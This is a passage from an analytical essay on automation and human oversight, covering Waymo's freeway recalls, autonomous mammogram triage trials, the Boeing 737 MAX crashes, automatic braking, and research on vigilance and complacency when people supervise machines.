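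Robotaxis have had similar trouble on freeways. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports 13 incidents involving construction zones in April and May 2026, after which Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it could update them. The cars were back on freeways by the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents, these in closed lanes, between 1 October and 9 November. A day after the last of these, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to get past police officers who were deliberately slowing the traffic.

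Starting 11 November, California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway trips elsewhere. Waymo then issued two recalls on the same day, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerned cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected. The other concerned the closed lanes, for which Waymo's only remedy at the end of November was to stay off freeways.

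The injury figures exclude the closed-lane incidents because nobody was hurt, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo's record is therefore strong evidence about city streets but almost none about the roads where California found an "imminent hazard".

These cases also weaken the claim that one car's failure leads to improvements in every car. An update reaches every car, but it may not fix the fault, and until one does, every car has it. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, and a recall can't correct their behavior. Without the rate per mile for human drivers, it is hard to say whether 19 violations in one city is a lot.

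### What people still do in a driverless service

A driverless taxi company still needs people. When a car meets something it cannot interpret, such as an unusual lane closure, it can send a request for help to a worker in an office. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the worker looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a route, while the car keeps driving itself. Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows the industry's best practice. Other employees rescue stuck cars, or clean and charge the fleet at depots. Engineers decide which roads the cars may use, investigate failures and write software updates.

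This counts as full automation because the system does not rely on a remote worker to brake for a child who runs into the road. But the workers' answers can still affect safety. If a worker wrongly tells a car that a lane is open, the car may drive into it.

Remote workers can also become a bottleneck. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some of them first sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer, leaving cars stopped in the road. Human drivers would have made some bad decisions at those junctions, but they would not have depended on remote staff to proceed.

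Replacing the driver therefore moves human judgement out of the car. Some of it goes to a remote worker who helps many cars, and most goes to engineers who make their decisions weeks or months before the journey. The engineers have more time to think than a driver does, but their mistakes can affect every car.

### Closing mammograms without a radiologist

In breast screening, full automation has begun with the easiest cases. On 2 September 2026 the Berlin company Vara (2026) announced European certification for software that can report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The company says no other breast-imaging software has this permission. In 2018, American regulators approved software that diagnoses diabetic eye disease on its own.

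The software may close an examination on its own only if it classifies it as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist still reads every other image. The certificate covers organised screening of the general population and excludes women who already have symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. Since nearly all screening mammograms are normal, even a cautious version could save radiologists a great deal of reading. Whether programmes may use it depends on each country's screening guidelines.

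The evidence is less direct than the announcement suggests. Vara points to PRAIM, a very large German study, but The Next Web notes that PRAIM tested software that supported two human readers. Radiologists in the study chose when to use the software, and MedTech Dive reports that Vara funded the study. The company has not named the body that assessed the product.

AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes an earlier study that came closer to the approved use. Researchers tested the approach on past mammograms, including 2,793 with cancer and 80,058 without. When the software read every image alone, its sensitivity was 84.6%, lower than the average radiologist's 87.2%. The researchers then had it close only the cases it classified as normal with high confidence and help radiologists with the rest. Sensitivity rose to 89.8%, specificity also improved, and the software could have closed 63%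 of the examinations. A machine that is worse than a person overall can evidently still take over part of the job if it can identify the cases it handles well.

### The Córdoba trial

In the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested this idea with 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 as they came for screening. The trial used Transpara, a rival to Vara's software. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes the trial in detail.

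The Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, examinations that scored 7 or less counted as normal and no radiologist read them. Two radiologists read the rest with the software's help. Each woman's images also went through ordinary double reading without software, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women, and no woman depended on the software alone.

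Ordinary double reading took 62,602 readings and found 198 cancers. The AI strategy took 22,768 readings, 64% fewer, and found 228.

The software closed 19,917 examinations, including 11 in which ordinary reading found cancer. Nine of the 11 used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional picture. According to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a report from the manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, ten of the 11 cancers (91%) were each spotted by only one of the two human readers, so those ten may have been hard to see.

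Anyone deciding whether to close such cases has to weigh those 11 cancers against the radiologists' time. Reading the closed examinations twice would take 39,834 readings, or about 3,600 for each cancer found. In the examinations that the software passed on, radiologists found a cancer about every 100 readings. A programme short of radiologists could probably find more cancers by using the time differently, for instance to screen more women.

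However, the extra cancers were found in the images that two radiologists read with the software's help, and closing cases can only cause cancers to be missed. A programme that kept the software's help but still had people read every image might find as many as 239 cancers, for nearly three times the work. That assumes the radiologists would still notice the 11 cancers after seeing that the software had given them a low score.

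ScreenPoint Medical compares the 11 cancers missed with its software, Transpara, to the 54 missed without it. This makes the product look better than it should, because radiologists using the AI strategy also overlooked 13 cancers in the images they did read, for a total of 24 missed. The company does state plainly that Transpara's certificate does not cover autonomous use.

The AI strategy also recalled more women, 5.5% compared with 4.8%, and so failed the trial's test for recalls. For every 1,000 women, it led to about seven extra recalls and detected one extra cancer. That result would meet the cancer target that EDITH's researchers set in England but far exceed their limit of two extra recalls. The trial also could not count the cancers that both strategies missed and that women discovered between screenings.

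The result is still promising, and researchers in Norway found something similar in past images. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that software there could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Researchers in MASAI, a large Swedish trial described by ecancer, were more cautious and had at least one radiologist read even the low-risk images.

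### Monitoring a machine that works alone

Software that did well in a trial can do worse in a clinic with different X-ray machines or a different group of women. This happened when researchers installed Google's mammography software at 12 sites in the London study of 9,266 cases. They had to reset the score at which it flagged an image, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

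Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, tracks changes in equipment, daily performance and the rates of recall and cancer detection at each site. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every scan. Vara compares this to an autopilot that hands control back to the pilots.

Some of these signals appear much sooner than others. A new X-ray machine may change the software's scores within days, but a fall in cancer detection takes far longer to show. Suppose a site screens 1,000 women a month and normally finds six cancers. Chance alone will move that number up or down by two or three. If the software began wrongly closing the case of one woman with cancer each month, about two years could pass before the shortfall clearly stood out from chance. Pooling data from many sites would help, unless the fault affected only one of them.

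Going back to human reading also requires enough radiologists. In Córdoba, a return to full double reading would have nearly tripled the number of readings. A clinic that had let its radiologists go, or never replaced those who retired, could not handle that increase at short notice. Women would have to wait, though this is safer than having nobody at the controls of an aircraft.

Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires. The Next Web notes that this requirement will not apply to medical devices until August 2028. It is debatable whether ATMON would meet it, since people would oversee a site's performance and no longer see each case.

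### The Boeing 737 MAX

Automation can also introduce a new danger. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose rise too readily in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

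Boeing did not mention the MCAS software in the pilots' manuals. It assumed that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would recognise a familiar fault, a tail motor that keeps running, and switch the motor off within seconds.

On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered the flight-control software MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, cut power to the stabilizer motor and landed safely. Their written report left out much of what had happened. The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft, tried for several minutes to counter the software, and crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

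Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration then told pilots how to respond, but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew met the same failure and cut power to the motor that moved the tail. They were flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand, so they switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people aboard died. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never to push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up.

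Critics of automation see the crashes as confirming Bainbridge's warning that designers' errors get built into the machine, in this case into every aircraft of the type. They can also point out that on 28 October people saved a flight that the software was endangering.

Supporters of full automation reply that the 737 MAX was not fully automated. Boeing accepted a system that depended on one sensor partly because it counted on pilots to catch a failure. Without pilots, its engineers would have had to make the aircraft survive a broken sensor on its own. This is a good argument about how engineers should design a machine that works alone, but a manufacturer under commercial pressure might not design it that way, and a regulator might not notice. Boeing knew about the fault after the first crash, and more than four months later its aircraft were still flying with the same software.

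## Sharing the task so that the person keeps working

Some engineers and researchers think we don't have to choose between better operators and automation. They argue that a machine can add safety while a person keeps doing the job every day, which preserves skills the person would lose by only watching. The machine might be a safeguard that steps in at the last moment, the person and the machine might both judge the same case, or the machine might take the cases it handles reliably and pass the rest to the person.

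### Brakes that act when the driver does not

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar machine that guards a person. A camera or radar measures the gap to the vehicle ahead and how quickly it is closing. If a crash looks likely, the system warns the driver, then brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

The system can wait until very late to brake because a computer reacts faster than a person. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 15 metres per second (34 mph) and can slow by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 15² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 14 metres to stop, so the last chance to brake comes about 0.9 seconds before impact. A driver who has not noticed the queue by then cannot react in time. The system therefore takes over very little of an attentive driver's work. At twice the speed the car needs 56 metres to stop, so the system has to recognise the hazard from much further away,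 when the driver might still be about to steer around it.

The best evidence on whether this works comes from a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. The researchers did not know how far each car had travelled, so they used crashes in which a car was hit from behind as a rough measure of how much it was on the road. A car's own automatic brakes should do little to prevent those. They then calculated

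reduction = 1 − (*S*₁ ÷ *C*₁) ÷ (*S*₀ ÷ *C*₀)

where *S* is the number of cars that ran into the vehicle ahead, *C* is the number hit from behind, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without the system. If cars without it hit someone 100 times for every 100 times they were hit, and cars with it did so 51 times, the reduction is 49%.

After adjusting for factors such as the driver's age and the weather, PARTS estimated that automatic braking reduced these crashes by 49.1%. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with at least a moderate injury and 41.8% for those with a serious or fatal one. Newer systems did better, reducing these crashes by 51.6% in cars from model years 2021–2023, compared with 45.5% in those from 2015–2017.

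A car that brakes hard by itself may get hit from behind more often, which would increase *C*₁ and make this method exaggerate the benefit. However, NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports that a separate analysis using actual mileage found a 50% reduction, close to the 48% from the crash-based method. The researchers knew only whether a car had the system, and some drivers may have switched it off, so the benefit of a system that is switched on could be somewhat larger.

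These figures already include any rear-end crashes caused by complacency about automatic braking. If drivers with the system looked at their phones more often, some of the extra danger would appear as rear-end crashes, which still fell by half. The figures would not show an increase in other types of crash, such as running off the road.

Other guards have had much smaller effects. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists reduced the relevant crashes by 8.5%. Lane-departure warnings, which help only if the driver responds, had no clear effect on their own. Combined with automatic steering corrections, they led to 5.3% fewer crashes in which a single car left the road.

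Nearly all new American cars now have automatic braking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, announced in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that 20 carmakers had completed a voluntary pledge to fit it to at least 95% of vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. The pledge required little of the systems, which could qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in one of two low-speed tests.

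A federal rule would require much more, including avoiding other vehicles at up to 62 mph and detecting pedestrians in the dark. In November 2026 NHTSA proposed postponing it from 2029 to 2031. According to the agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that the systems still have trouble at high speed and in low light. The agency also asked for evidence on how often cars brake for no reason, because a sudden stop on a motorway can cause the kind of crash the system is meant to prevent.

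### Pulling up before the ground

Fighter jets have a more drastic safeguard. A hard turn can make a pilot black out, and one who is concentrating on a target can lose track of the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When pulling up immediately is almost the only way to avoid the ground, the software rolls the aircraft upright, pulls the nose up hard and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness over Arizona while his instructor, in another jet, was shouting at him to recover.

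The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither count comes from a controlled comparison, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive has little chance of recovering unaided, so most of these saves are probably real. Aviation Week reports that the US Navy now plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

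The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command, which is in charge of the Air Force's fighters, says the system should act only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

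The 737 MAX shows why those priorities matter. Its MCAS software was also meant to step in briefly while a person flew, but it kept intervening when nothing was wrong. A guard has to reliably avoid unnecessary interventions, as well as act correctly when it does intervene.

### Guardian and Chauffeur

The Toyota Research Institute named two ways of using the same driving technology. In "Chauffeur", the car does all the driving. In "Guardian", a person drives, and the car corrects the driver only to prevent a crash. Gill Pratt, who led the institute, compared Guardian to the flight controls of a modern fighter, where the pilot uses the stick to indicate a manoeuvre and a computer works out how to perform it within safe limits.

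In 2019 Pratt described a three-car crash in California involving one of the institute's test cars, which a person was driving. Engineers reconstructed the crash from the car's sensor recordings and concluded that Guardian could have avoided it or made it less severe by accelerating out of the way, which an ordinary emergency brake would not have done.

Guardian can be useful long before the technology is good enough for Chauffeur. Automatic braking prevents about half of the rear-end crashes that drivers would otherwise cause, but a driverless car that failed to brake for half the hazards in its path would be unusable. With Guardian, the driver also gets as much practice as before.

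However, a guard can correct only mistakes that can still be corrected in the last second or two. Waymo's driverless taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds than human drivers on similar streets, a bigger reduction than automatic braking has achieved for rear-end crashes alone. Extending a guard to more situations also means conflicting with the driver's actions more often. A driver who crosses the centre line may be falling asleep or giving a cyclist room, and the system has to distinguish between the two. Toyota has used parts of the idea in production cars, but Guardian as Pratt described it remained a research project, so no crash record shows how well it would handle such cases.

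### The MASAI trial

Medical imaging does not call for last-second intervention, so software and a radiologist usually share the task by examining the same image. The largest randomised test of this so far is the Swedish MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary double reading or to reading with Transpara, the software later used in Córdoba.

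*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's procedure. The software, Transpara, scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or less, and two read each one that scored 10, a group that made up 7.2% of the total. The radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored at least 8, but the radiologists were supposed to finish their own reading before displaying the marks. They were told to recall any woman whose examination was in roughly the top 1% for risk, unless the software had made an obvious mistake.

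The main result came later because it depended on interval cancers, which women discover between screenings or within two years of their last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported it in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
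| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalls that were false alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

So the radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

The trial's main test was whether the new method was non-inferior, meaning no more than 20% worse than the old one, a margin the researchers chose in advance. The software group had 12% fewer interval cancers, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Because 18% is within the margin, the method passed. But a difference of this size could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't establish that the software reduces interval cancers. A small increase is also possible, and a trial of this length cannot show whether fewer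 women die.

Most of the increase in sensitivity comes from finding 76 more cancers at screening, and only a little from having about 11 fewer interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without, so sensitivity was 338 ÷ 420 with the software and 262 ÷ 355 without it.

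Many of the other 65 or so cancers might have turned up at the next screening, in which case the software found them earlier. Others might never have caused trouble, and treating them would be overdiagnosis, a known harm of screening. Hernström and colleagues point out that most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the software group did not have more of the least aggressive cancers still confined to the milk ducts. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the slowest-growing kind. If the software is mostly finding cancers early, the next round of screening should turn up fewer in that group. The trial's lead investigator, Kristina Lång, said in AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to study that round.

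### What the radiologists contributed

MASAI's designers deliberately let the software influence the radiologists. They hoped a low score would make them less inclined to recall a healthy woman, and a high score would make them look harder. This is risky when the score is wrong, but hiding the marks at first gave the radiologists a chance to form their own view.

The radiologists often overrode the software. It put 655 examinations in the highest-risk group, and they recalled 38.9% of those women, but did not recall the other 400 or so despite the instruction. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists should have the final decision, because recalling everyone would have caused many more false alarms. That seems right, but the radiologists could have been wrong to override the software in some of those 400 cases. Lång's team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which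 were visible on the original images.

The trial tested a package of measures against double reading, so it cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the instruction to recall. England's EDITH trial, now recruiting, may help because it tests two uses of software against ordinary double reading.

MASAI also gives evidence on whether sharing the task keeps people in practice. Radiologists read each woman's images an average of 2.07 times under the old system and 1.15 times with the software. If a programme kept all its staff, a radiologist who used to read 8,000 examinations a year would read about 4,500, fewer than the 5,000 that the British programme expects. A programme short of radiologists could avoid this drop by dividing the readings among fewer people. The trial's sixteen radiologists were mostly experienced, and it did not test how well they read without the software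 afterwards.

### PRAIM and its safety net

Germany's PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, was much larger, with 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. It was observational, so researchers recorded ordinary practice without assigning anyone at random. Two radiologists read every examination, and either could choose to use Vara's software. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used it and 5.7 when neither did. After adjustment, the detection rate was about 18% higher with the software. Radiologists also recalled slightly fewer women with it.

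Because radiologists chose when to use the software, the two groups of examinations may have differed in ways that affected the result. A radiologist might prefer the software for easy images, or better radiologists might use it more. The researchers adjusted for who read each examination and for the software's assessment of it, but not for any unrecorded reasons for using the software. PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that the software caused the improvement, though it shows that the arrangement can work across many clinics.

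One part of the software worked much like automatic braking. If a radiologist marked an examination as normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The alert appeared in 1.5% of examinations read with the software, and 204 of the women for whom it appeared were found to have cancer. The second radiologist would have caught some of these cancers anyway. The alert appeared only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal, so it could not have influenced that judgement, although a separate label that the software gave to normal-looking examinations could have.

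Software can be a useful second reader partly because it tends to miss different cancers than people do. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK. The software flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, which the original human readers had not caught. In a simulation where it replaced the second reader, detection rose by 17.7% and reading time fell by 32%. The simulation had to assume how radiologists would settle disagreements with the software, and they might not do so as well in a busy clinic.

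### Leaving the person with the harder cases

Another way to share the work is to let the machine deal with the cases it can handle with high confidence and give the rest to a person. Examples are software that closes clearly normal mammograms and a Level 3 car that handles motorway traffic but hands back control before roadworks. The person keeps practising, but on a different mix of cases.

In the Córdoba trial, radiologists found 6.3 cancers per 1,000 examinations with ordinary reading, and about 20 per 1,000 in the examinations that remained after the software had closed almost two-thirds of them. Seeing cancer more often could make radiologists more alert. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe slipped the same test cases into radiologists' ordinary screening work and into a test in which half the images showed cancer.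 The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work, where cancer was rare, and 12% in the test.

Recalls in Córdoba did not become more accurate, although a higher share of cancers should also have had that effect. Under ordinary reading, radiologists recalled about 4% of healthy women, and about 13% of all the women they recalled had cancer. If they had recalled the same 4% of healthy women among the examinations the software passed on, about a third of the women recalled would have had cancer. Instead, they recalled about 15% of all women in that group, and the share of recalled women with cancer was still 13%. The remaining healthy images presumably looked the most like cancer, and high scores from the software may have encouraged radiologists to recall women.

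The work may also become more tiring when every image is difficult. A trainee who sees few ordinary images may not learn how much healthy breasts vary, which is part of learning to recognise an abnormal one. Similarly, drivers get less practice if the car takes over on easy roads, but they still need their skill, mainly when conditions are bad.

A more refined method gives a case to a person who is likely to do better on it, even when the machine is confident in its own answer. Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (2023), built a system that used past cases to estimate whether the software or the clinicians were more likely to be right for each range of the software's scores, and assigned new cases accordingly. On past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms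 than double reading, without missing more cancers. But the estimates come from clinicians who were reading every kind of case, and their performance may change once the system sends them only some.

### Do pairs beat the better partner?

Most clinical trials of AI compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinicians, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, both of which have randomised trials. But a person using AI can do better than a person alone and still do worse than AI alone. MASAI, a breast-screening trial, had no group in which AI made the decisions by itself, so it cannot show whether doctors using AI do better than AI alone.

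Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone. The pairs tended to beat the better partner when that was the person and to fall short when it was the AI. They also tended to fall short on tasks that involved choosing an answer, while results looked more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as writing. Most of the experiments used older AI systems, and many used volunteers with no special expertise, so the average is a poor guide to how well experts would do with current systems.

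Radiologists can have the same problem. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) asked 180 radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI program's estimate of the chance of each disease and sometimes without. The program was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. The estimates helped when the program was confident and hurt accuracy when it was uncertain. Giving the radiologists the patient's medical history, which the program did not have, did improve their accuracy.

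Experiments with chatbots have had mixed results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored only two percentage points higher than those who could not, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), also by Goh and colleagues, tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and care. Doctors with the model scored about 6.5 points higher than those without it but roughly the same as the model alone, so there was no clear benefit from adding the doctor. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, which makes it harder for a doctor to add anything on written cases. Real patients differ from written cases because somebody has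 to examine them and decide which facts to write down.

### How a pair loses accuracy

Suppose that a person and a machine classify cases as either healthy or diseased, and that the machine gives its answer first. The pair does better than the machine alone only if the person corrects more of its mistakes than they introduce. If *m* is the share of cases the machine gets right, *c* is the person's catch rate, and *f* is the share of the machine's right answers that the person wrongly overrules, the pair is more accurate when

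*c*(1 − *m*) > *fm*.

Suppose a machine is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person checking it catches 4 of its 10 mistakes. The person improves the result only if they overrule fewer than 4 of the 90 right answers. If they overrule 8, the pair gets only 86 cases right. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the person still catches 40% of its mistakes, about 4 false overrides in every 1,000 cases are enough to cancel the benefit. A person who helped an earlier version of the machine can therefore worsen the results of a better version, even if their own judgement has not changed.

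Radiologists struggle with this for two reasons, Agarwal and colleagues found. They gave the software's estimate too little weight relative to their own opinion, and they treated the two as separate pieces of evidence when both came largely from the same X-ray. If a radiologist's opinion and the software's estimate both rely on the same faint shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be. People can also give software too much weight and follow a wrong suggestion that they would have rejected unaided.

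Information can also get lost between the person and the machine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical problems. Chatbots that received the full descriptions named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who didn't use them. Some left out important symptoms, and some failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Doctors should be better at both, but they still have to decide what to tell the machine and which parts of its answer to use.

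Overall accuracy is not always the right measure, because some mistakes are worse than others. AuntMinnie reported that in ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish trial that tried several combinations on the same women, software alone and software with one radiologist both performed about as well as two radiologists. Software with one radiologist found 261 cancers and recalled 1,556 women, while software alone found 246 and recalled 861. Adding the radiologist therefore meant finding 15 more cancers and recalling 695 more women, or about 46 extra recalls for each extra cancer. A programme might or might not accept that trade-off. It could also find more cancers with software alone by lowering the score at which the software flags an image, but that would increase recalls too.

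In that trial, two radiologists discussed the examinations that "software alone" flagged before anyone recalled the women, as Hernström and colleagues explain. The radiologist who made the first reading did not know what the software had found, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The trial therefore shows what a radiologist and software can do when they assess examinations separately and somebody else combines their results. This arrangement avoids some of the problems Agarwal found but requires more meetings.

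*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a later experiment by Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, suggests that dividing the cases may be better than discussing them. People online checked whether statements were true, with or without an AI's estimate. They relied too little on the estimates and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones along with its estimate. Almost all the benefit came from the automatic decisions rather than from showing people the estimates. However, the policy maximises accuracy for people as they are now and ignores what they might forget after years of seeing only the uncertain cases. It also leaves nobody to notice when the AI is confident and wrong.

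## Having a person watch an automated system

People usually guard against a machine that is confident and wrong by having a person watch it and step in. This lets them use the machine before it is good enough to work alone. Suppose a car's software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, which would be intolerable in a driverless taxi. If a driver catches nine mistakes in ten, only one every 100,000 miles goes uncorrected, and the engineers can learn from all ten. Waymo tested its cars for years with employees behind the wheel before it let the cars drive without them.

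Supervisors catch failures. The first Lion Air crew landed safely despite the 737 MAX's faulty software, and MASAI's radiologists overrode many of the software's high scores, most of which were presumably false alarms. Unlike software, a supervisor can also explain a decision afterwards and answer for it in court.

All of this depends on the catch rate, and several different problems can lower it.

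### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for German submarines on radar missed more of them the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in regular steps and respond to the rare steps that were twice as long. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. In later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

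In many experiments, people could still tell a signal from background as the watch went on, but they wanted more evidence before reporting one, so their false alarms fell along with their correct detections. After seeing very few signals, they had reasonably concluded that the next flicker was probably nothing. They were not necessarily drowsy, and coffee would not have changed that conclusion. The ability to perceive signals declined mainly in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a fast stream of events.

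A drop of 10% is modest, and a road is more interesting to watch than Mackworth's dial. Some experiments in which people monitored many displays found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. People can also look in the right direction without paying attention, as pilots do when their thoughts wander while they monitor an autopilot.

### Failures too rare to expect

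People also miss things simply because they are rare, even at the start of a watch and with unlimited time to look. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Wolfe also worked on a study by Evans and colleagues, in which radiologists missed more cancers in ordinary screening than in a laboratory test where cancer was common. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 test cases, 50 of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. All six radiologists who later took the laboratory test found seven of those 15, so those seven were not too faint to see. The two settings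 differed in other ways too, but lower effort in screening is an unlikely explanation, since people presumably try harder when they think the patient is real.

Part of the problem may be haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who seldom find anything get into the habit of answering "no" too quickly, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct themselves. This probably explains some laboratory results better than those of the radiologists, who had to complete a report on each case.

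Stephen Mitroff later studied much rarer targets using a mobile game about airport security. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Machine failures can easily be that rare. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software finds 85% of the cancers, it misses a cancer in fewer than 1 woman in 1,000. These misses are several times rarer than cancer itself, and they become rarer as the software improves. Radiologists looking for them probably won't do as badly as people playing a game on their phones, but they may still overlook a larger share of the software's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer.

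### Complacency after long reliability

A person who has other things to do may also stop checking a machine that seems dependable. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes two laboratory experiments that produced this effect. The 40 participants used a simple flight simulator in four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to step in when it missed one.

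For some participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, either high (it handled 87.5% of faults) or low (about 56%). For others, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught about 33% of the system's failures, compared with 82% for those whose system varied in reliability.

When participants only had to monitor the system, however, they caught nearly all its failures, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from how people divided their attention when they were busy. They could monitor the system, but monitoring was the first task they dropped when they had other work to do.

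Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone who checks a reliable instrument as often as its reliability warrants will still miss some failures between checks. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a sensible person would check and show that people check less often. This criticism of the term is fair, but the safety problem remains, because even a sensible supervisor may catch only a small share of failures.

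### Following the machine against the evidence

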